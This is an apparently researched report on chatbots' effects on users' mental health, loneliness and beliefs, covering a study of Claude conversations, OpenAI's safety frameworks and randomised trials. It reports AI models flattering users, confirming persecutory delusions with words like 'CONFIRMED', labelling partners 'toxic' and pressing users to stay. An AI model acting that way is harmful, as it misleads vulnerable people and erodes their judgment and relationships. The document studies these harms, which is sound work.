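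Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In about one in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This was not necessarily because of anything Claude did, but potential distortion was more common in those conversations. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

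Claude's averages may understate the rates for chatbots that people use more for personal matters. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Claude misled people more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by inventing things, which it seldom did. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users built on each confirmation, so their beliefs grew as the conversation went on. In other groups, Claude declared people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Some people who sent these messages came back to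 say that they had immediately regretted it, or that "it wasn't me".

#### A rise without a known cause

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time by rating more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

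The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models can't explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain it either, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Perhaps people had become more comfortable telling a chatbot about their troubles. The mix of people who click the feedback buttons may also have changed. If better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the feedback even if their number stays the same. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

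#### Users liked these conversations

People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three distortions. Ratings were also above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below average when they had done something they seemed to regret. This makes sense, because people can object only to harm they have noticed.

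The finding is some evidence from real use for the earlier worry about thumbs-up data, but it does not show that the distortion caused the high ratings. People in intense personal conversations may simply be more grateful, and no one knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers also used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 invented prompts. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. So this reward model did not push Claude towards taking over people's decisions, but it would not have corrected that tendency either.

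This deference may be harmless, just as most patients are right to defer to their doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Their framework counts deferring as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices at odds with a person's values. Their count of potential distortions therefore includes an unknown number of people who got good advice and were happy to follow it.

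### One user over time

The study covered a huge number of conversations but judged each one separately. Sharma and colleagues explain that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Their tool has language models read the conversations and shows researchers only summaries of large groups of them. Because Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the analysis of trends had to use the feedback data.

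These restrictions protect users' privacy. To follow a user for a year, a company would have to link that person's most private conversations into something like a medical file, which many users would consider a harm in itself. But the restrictions also make the numbers harder to interpret. The 76,000 conversations a day could involve 76,000 people or a much smaller number who come back several times.

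The method can also miss the heaviest users. Suppose a man asks Claude every morning whether to text his girlfriend, every noon whether to speak up at work, and every evening whether to call his mother, and opens a new conversation each time. An occasional "should I send this now?" counts as mild on the rating scale, so all three conversations may get the mildest rating above none. The same questions in one long conversation could be rated severe.

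Harm that appears later is also hard to see. A person who loses a friend over a message that Claude wrote may never mention it to Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a lower bound. They recommend interviews, studies that link several sessions, and randomised trials.

Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the donated companion-app histories covered 92 days on average, but half covered a few hours or less. Huang and colleagues' code of conduct includes rules on excessive notifications and on letting users limit their time, but their benchmark leaves these out because testing replies can't show whether a product follows them.

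Online forums can show what happens between conversations. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one on the dangers of AI and one on chatbot addiction. Difficulty with self-control was the most common theme, and people also wrote about relapse and recovery, which no single transcript would show. A forum about addiction attracts people who feel addicted, so a company can use such posts to learn which problems to look for, but not to estimate how common they are.

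### The whole user base

The A/B test is the only step in OpenAI's 2025 launch routine that compares groups of users, so it is the best suited to finding a slight shift in very many people. OpenAI uses it to measure approval and usage, but a company could also leave a randomly chosen group on the older model for three months, then ask them and users of the new model how often they had seen friends. This would be slower than counting clicks, and many users would ignore the survey, but it would provide the comparison that the estimates of distress among ChatGPT's users lack.

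OpenAI's firmest commitments about large-scale harm are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI tests new models for certain dangerous abilities, and it can't launch a model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards are good enough. An earlier trial version listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

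OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and doesn't include persuasion among its less urgent "research categories" either. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion in particular, and added that other companies' frameworks did not include it in the first place.

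After OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, persuasion no longer had a threshold that could hold up a launch. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence campaigns. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or as part of its ordinary rules for models.

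#### Why slow harm doesn't qualify

OpenAI said that many persuasion risks need solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and don't meet its criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that it was not possible with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or it can't feasibly be remedied. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

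Emotional reliance could conceivably meet the severity criterion, since even a very low death rate among 800 million users could mean thousands of deaths. It would be less likely to meet the last criterion, because the deaths would be spread over months and the company could withdraw the design. It might also fail the measurability criterion, because OpenAI uses that term for tests of what a model can do, and reliance depends on how people use it.

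There is a good argument for limiting these checks to severe harms. A company that releases a model capable of helping to start a pandemic may not get a second chance, so it has to prevent the harm. If a chatbot is slowly making people lonelier, the company can notice and change it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update. OpenAI also says its wider safety work covers many less severe harms. But the argument depends on somebody noticing the problem. The sycophantic update annoyed people within days, whereas a small rise in loneliness might annoy no one. Withdrawing the product also could not reverse any deaths that had already occurred.

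Persuasion is also only part of the problem. Political influence and emotional attachment can each occur without the other. A chatbot can become someone's only confidant without changing any of their political opinions, so restoring the old category would not necessarily have covered companionship.

#### Manipulation returns in a legal document

In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a related category, "harmful manipulation", as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. The term mostly refers to organised campaigns, such as election interference. The framework sets out tiers of increasing risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after launch to work better than testing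 beforehand.

That expectation is reasonable, because a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether one student or a thousand fake accounts asked for it, and the difference shows only in how it is used. Aggregate effects in general also show only in use. But without a tier or another stated limit, it is unclear what the monitoring would have to find before OpenAI changed or withdrew a model.

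The framework's example of severe harm also fits aggregate effects badly, because it refers to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". Sixty suicides in 60 towns would not be a single incident in any ordinary sense.

According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of how it handles the most serious risks. The company is now rewriting the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both link the rewrite to cybersecurity. But when Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, the first danger he mentioned was to mental health. He wrote that the company had seen "a preview" of models' potential impact on mental health that year, according to PYMNTS's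 *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*.

### Safeguards for users

Companies can also protect people without predicting which replies will harm them. A reminder to take a break, for example, responds to the length of a session, whatever the chatbot has said in it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and by October it had also added break reminders, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and begun passing sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the company's work with a Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians, and announces a "trusted contact" feature for adults. Together with OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, these measures are fair evidence that the company looks at more than single replies.

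Much less evidence exists on whether these measures work. The best evidence concerns the models' replies, which have improved on OpenAI's own tests and on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. For parental controls, OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement from families", which suggests parents use the controls, but not that their children are better off. Reminders would be easy to study, because OpenAI could show them to a random half of heavy users and compare the two groups' sleep or mood a month later.

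Such studies matter because safeguards can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that abrupt refusals distress some users, and someone in despair may see a transfer to a more cautious model as rejection. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a graduated response, with the company stepping in when worrying behaviours recur and combine rather than at the first affectionate message.

### Where the gaps are

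Some harms fall on people who never used the chatbot. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user's partner or friends can be harmed by the user's attachment to an AI, and that safety frameworks built around individual users overlook these people. It also argues that harms to a society differ in kind from harms to individuals and are more than their sum. That is true of the applicants with identical cover letters, but less true of rare, grave harms, which a company can add up.

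The table is organised by type of harm and by what a check would have to examine. It covers only OpenAI's published checks and the studies described above, so a cell marked "empty" does not mean that no company has tried such a check. All the tests that OpenAI has said can block a launch over a chatbot's manner are in the single-reply column.

| Type of harm | One reply | One conversation | One user over time | The whole user base |
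|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses to people in crisis | OpenAI's suicide and health tests | Ratings by Sharma and colleagues | Empty | OpenAI's weekly estimates |
| Flattery and false beliefs | OpenAI's sycophancy tests; Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Empty | Counts of conversations, but not of people |
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI's standard tests | Nguyen and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Partly covered by donated histories | OpenAI's weekly estimates |
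| Organised manipulation | A written rule | Empty | Investigations of misuse | Monitoring, with no stated limit |
| A slight shift in very many people | Empty | Empty | Research trials only | Empty |
| Harm to third parties, or from many conversations combined | Empty | Partly covered by ratings of verdicts on partners | Empty | Empty |

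## What happens to people who use these products for weeks or months?

Companies publish almost no research that tracks the same users over time, so most of the evidence comes from academic trials and surveys. These suggest that using a general chatbot or companion app for a few weeks changes the average adult's loneliness and mental health very little. Some of the larger studies do find effects, mostly small and unwelcome. But an app built around therapy techniques clearly helped distressed women, and very lonely people may also benefit. People usually enjoy the conversations whether or not they benefit from them.

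Researchers often report effects in standard deviations because their questionnaires use different scales. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past about 4% of its members, and an improvement of 0.3 would move them past about 12%.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, is the trial that found people more inclined to seek AI companionship after using relationship-seeking models. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal calculations that separates warm, personal replies from cold, formal ones. They could then add any amount of this direction, called a steering vector, while the model was writing:

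steered state = original state + *λ* × steering vector

At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is formal and distant. Users find the setting harder to override than a written instruction.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version people used, whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

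#### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it.

After the first conversation in the trial, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose by about the same amount for the relationship-avoiding ones. A company that compared the two after one session would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. People also found the relationship-seeking models no more helpful.

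Wanting followed a different course. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It also rose faster with them, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Moderately warm models got the most goodbyes, but warm models as a group did not clearly get more than cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

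Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal topics. The cases are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more, as also happens with many things that are good for people.

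#### A moderate dose works best

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at around *λ* = 0.5. At *λ* = +1, the model put people off, perhaps because they found so much emotion from a machine unsettling.

To see where commercial models fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like the trial's model at *λ* = 0.28, so the industry was moving towards the dose with the strongest effects.

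#### No gain in well-being

Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not carry over into the rest of their lives. By the end, users of warm and cold models had about the same emotional health on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small difference. There was also no clear difference in loneliness or social connection. The model's memory made almost no difference to these results.

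The topic did matter slightly. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, whereas the political group had improved. The personal conversations may therefore have failed to help people rather than directly harmed them.

Everyone in the main trial had a chatbot, so the comparison measures only the effect of the chatbot's warmth. It would show no difference if warm and cold chatbots both increased loneliness, or both reduced it, by the same amount.

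### Do heavy users fare worse because of the chatbot?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

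However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This does not show that the extra use harmed them, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She spends her evenings with the chatbot and is lonelier by the end of the month. In the data she looks the same as someone whom the chatbot made lonely, although it may have made her month more bearable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for a break-up in week two. To measure the effect of time, they would have had to assign it at random, for example by limiting a randomly chosen group to ten minutes a day.

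Participants were also less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but this isn't evidence that the chatbot helped. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and people who are unusually lonely when they join a study tend to be less lonely later anyway.

#### Following people for a year

Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Their results depended on the measure of loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question about it. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant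 loss of connection.

Both findings could be right. Somebody can feel more isolated for a few months without losing any friends, and a stable measure might not pick up the change. But using more than one measure also gives researchers more chances to find a pattern that is only noise. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others, in turn, had lower well-being.

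The strength of such an indirect link is the product of its steps. The link from use to time with others was −0.17, and the link from time with others to well-being was about 0.14, so the indirect link was tiny, at −0.02. The researchers also measured both steps in the same survey, so the order could be reversed, with people who see few friends turning to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey.

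The study is more informative about how use develops. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described companionship as part of the relationship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots most intensively at the start later confided in them more and were more likely to still be using them. But 108 people had stopped using Character.AI altogether.

### Asking people to start

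Researchers can avoid self-selection by asking a random half of participants to use a chatbot. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

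The trial had 12,365 participants, according to the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers preregistered their plan as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026) and expected to be able to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. A trial that sensitive can detect changes too small for any participant to notice, so the results can be statistically solid even if the harm to each person is slight.

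Unpleasant conversations probably didn't cause the harm, because people rated their conversations as enjoyable. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. That would fit the British trial, in which people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health.

But the trial tested the effect of instructing people to use chatbots in a particular way, and most people use them without instructions. Someone who has to find a personal problem to discuss every day may dwell on problems they would otherwise have forgotten. Participants also knew which group they were in and tracked their own compliance. Still, the finding about dinners is harder to attribute to mood or expectation than a loneliness rating is.

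Two smaller trials of chatbot use found little effect, good or bad. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

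People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. Yet they did not score higher on the questionnaire about social health. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement, or people who are fond of a chatbot tend to credit it with one. (The players attributed some humanlike qualities to the word games too.)

A trial with 155 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. So it is good evidence against a large effect in three weeks, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, whether helpful or harmful.

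In the other small trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a fellow first-semester student they didn't know or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in both other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than the journal did. But students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep going after the study ended. Li's explanation is that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any.

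### Asking people to stop

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt they had more social support. They spent no less time working. But their emotional state and broader well-being did not measurably improve.

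This result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described going back to people for this kind of help, although 42% of the written answers reported little or no change in social life. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, and removing its flattery and affection would not fix the problem.

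The effect was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it. The effect did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day.

This trial has several limitations. Before it ended, 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were busy with friends, those who remained would make that group look lonelier than it was. The researchers reweighted their data to account for the dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had measured. The participants also knew what they had given up, and the trial excluded anyone who wouldn't give it up for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most attached users.

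Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the other group, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant. People may have kept up their new social habits, or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Flattery and other people

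Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether weeks of agreement from a chatbot change how people feel about their friends and families. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics on which the user might be making a mistake, so flattery could do more damage than in an average conversation.

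By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because they were comparing their friends with a sycophantic chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and people were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask those close to them.

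The trial also found that the sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel less understood by other humans, less intellectually humble or worse in mood than the neutral one did. These null results deserve some weight, because feeling understood by others and humility were among the trial's main outcomes, whereas social satisfaction was an exploratory one.

Findings on how sycophantic AI affects people's conflicts with others are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' own test with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one, which avoided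 taking sides and did not argue with users. Earlier studies often compared sycophantic chatbots with default chatbots or with ones that push back. Some of the harm attributed to sycophancy may therefore come from users not having their own mistakes pointed out.

Users might not welcome the correction. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was more useful.

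### Where chatbots helped

De Freitas, whose later audit found companion apps pressing users to stay, also led some of the best-known research in the apps' favour. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, a chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. People who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

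Relief right after a conversation has some value, particularly late at night when friends are asleep, but it is a different outcome from being less lonely a month later.

Some longer studies of lonely people report lasting benefits. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. After one, three and five months, those who used Replika were less lonely than those who received standard psychological support. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though the decline alone does not show that the chatbot caused it.

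The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a more specialised product. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, which teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what lifts their mood. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress and gave a random half free access. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, within the range of 0.20 to 0.60 the researchers cite for psychotherapy. Severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. The women with access also slept better, missed less work and were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month.

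The women got these benefits from very little use. In the first week, 82% of those with access opened the app, but only 36% were active after two months and fewer than 10% after six. Total use averaged 242 minutes, not much more than participants in the British trial spent with their chatbots in four weeks. Angelucci and colleagues also gave some women, chosen at random, three extra months of access. This raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit, probably because the women had already learned the exercises and habits that helped.

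Mindsurf would look like a failing product by the usual measures of engagement. The researchers point out that a company selling subscriptions would capture only part of the value, because most of the benefit comes early but revenue depends on people staying.

The trial does not show that the chatbot itself caused the measured effect, because the app also contained a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments. The women knew whether they had access and reported their own symptoms, which may have inflated it. Mindsurf also keeps its chatbot to mental health topics, scans messages for signs of acute distress and has professionals review some conversations, so the result doesn't show that a companion app without these measures would have the same effect.

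### Why the results differ

The trials often answer different questions because they compare different things.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | More attachment, same well-being |
| OpenAI and MIT | Voice or text; type of conversation | 4 weeks | No clear differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | 4 weeks | Lonelier with AI |
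| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference in loneliness |
| Li's student trial | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Only the fellow student clearly helped |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfied with social life |
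| Angelucci and colleagues | Therapy-based app or no app | 6 months | Better mental health |

The clearest finding shared by the studies is that a pleasant conversation is a poor predictor of later benefit. The British participants, the French participants and the students who texted a chatbot all enjoyed their conversations or felt better after them, but no group was measurably better off for it weeks later. Thumbs-up ratings and return rates would not have revealed this lack of measurable benefit.

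The French and American trials also suggest that AI use displaces time with other people, since participants ate alone more often when they added AI conversations and saw others more when they gave AI up. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others. Their participants had only 12 conversations, on topics they chose from a list, and that may have been too few to replace much human contact.

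The studies of loneliness disagree less than they seem to. De Freitas and colleagues measured it soon after a conversation, whereas Fréget and colleagues measured it after a month, and a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening while adding to it over several weeks. The Replika trial was too small to contradict the French one. The British trial was large, but everyone in it had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

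The conflict between the French trial and the Mindsurf trial is harder to explain. Both were large and compared AI with no new AI, but they got opposite results. The products differed. Mindsurf teaches exercises that people can continue without it, while the French participants could talk to any AI tool about anything personal. Mindsurf's participants were also distressed women who had answered an advertisement about emotional well-being, so they wanted help and had more room to improve than the average French adult. A trial that gave distressed people either a therapy app or an ordinary assistant would show how much of the difference is due to the product. A trial with teenagers would also be useful, since all these trials recruited adults or university students.

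## Do effects on users add up to an effect on society?

Effects on users can add up to an effect on society, but a trial of individual users isn't enough to show it. One also has to know how many people use the product in the way the trial tested, what they would otherwise have done, and what happens to the people around them. Researchers have rough estimates of how large the effects are and some data on use, but they know little about what chatbots replace or how chatbots affect people who don't use them. The best evidence of a change across many people is about their writing rather than their feelings.

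### From a trial to a population

In the French trial, adults who had a personal conversation with an AI tool every day became lonelier. Suppose these daily conversations raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations and one ChatGPT user in ten has them. The average rise across all users is then 0.01 standard deviations, and applying the 0.1 increase to all 800 million users would overstate the total effect tenfold.

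Personal conversations seem to be a small part of what people use ChatGPT for. Zhao and colleagues cite a classification of more than 1.1 million conversations, in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, looking for information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, but those messages could come from a few users who talk about little else or from many who do so occasionally.

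Benefits to users can also fail to add up to benefits for society. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to government labour records. It found no effect on earnings or working hours after two years and ruled out effects larger than 2%, even among workers who reported large gains from chatbots. Those workers may have misjudged their gains, or filled the time they saved with other tasks. Users' reports of harm may likewise be a poor guide to effects on society.

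### What a slight shift can do

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in 1985 why a small average effect can still matter. As *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* summarises it, the many people at small or moderate risk may account for more cases of a disease than the few at high risk. Rose compared two kinds of policy, which Stephen John describes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*. "High-risk strategies" reduce large risks to a few people, and "population strategies" reduce small risks to many. Showing a crisis hotline to a suicidal user is a high-risk strategy. Making the default model slightly less flattering for everyone would be a population strategy, and hardly any user would notice the benefit.

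In the invented loneliness example, where scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations would increase the share of people above the line from 2.28% to 2.87%. Among 800 million people, that is about 4.8 million more. A rise of just 0.02 standard deviations would add about 880,000.

Real distress scores have a different distribution, though. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* reports that, except at the low end, they follow an exponential pattern, in which the number of people falls by a constant proportion with each further point. If 2.28% of people again start above the line, adding 0.1 standard deviations to everyone's score puts 1.9 million more people above it, instead of 4.8 million. But if the product raises each person's distress in proportion to their existing score, the same average rise puts 7.5 million more above it. Both cases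 would give the same result in a trial that reports only the average.

Distress across a whole population can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *How is the distribution of psychological distress changing over time?* compares Britons born in 1958 with those born in 1970. At age 33 or 34, 24.7% of the older group reported at least two symptoms, compared with 42.3% of the younger group. Given changes of that size, a national rise or fall in distress since ChatGPT's launch would be very weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects.

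A randomised trial gets around this, because the background trend affects both groups equally. But it has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the rule is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the shift in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.02 requires about 39,000. A study that compares the numbers of people above the cut-off, instead of average scores, needs about 11,000 per group even for the larger shift. The French trial had 12,365 participants in total, so it was probably too small to detect a shift of 0.02, whether that shift was a benefit or the harm that adds 880,000 cases in the bell-curve example.

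### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin, who has researched AI persuasion, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot does harm or good depends on what its use is compared with. Researchers can choose any comparison that suits their question, but if they want to know how chatbots affect society, the right comparison is with what people would actually have been doing otherwise.

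Tappin's main example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science* in which a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. The study also found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one of the experiments, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a chatbot, few people would have taken their quarrel to someone like that. They would have told a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them more than the chatbot does. So the experiments are useful to a company choosing between two versions of a model, but they can't establish that chatbots have made people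 worse at apologising.

The choice of comparison also matters in studies of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger online did, and more than watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts. Nobody in the study spent the time with a friend. Tappin raises a similar problem with a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. It reduced people's symptoms compared with a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse.

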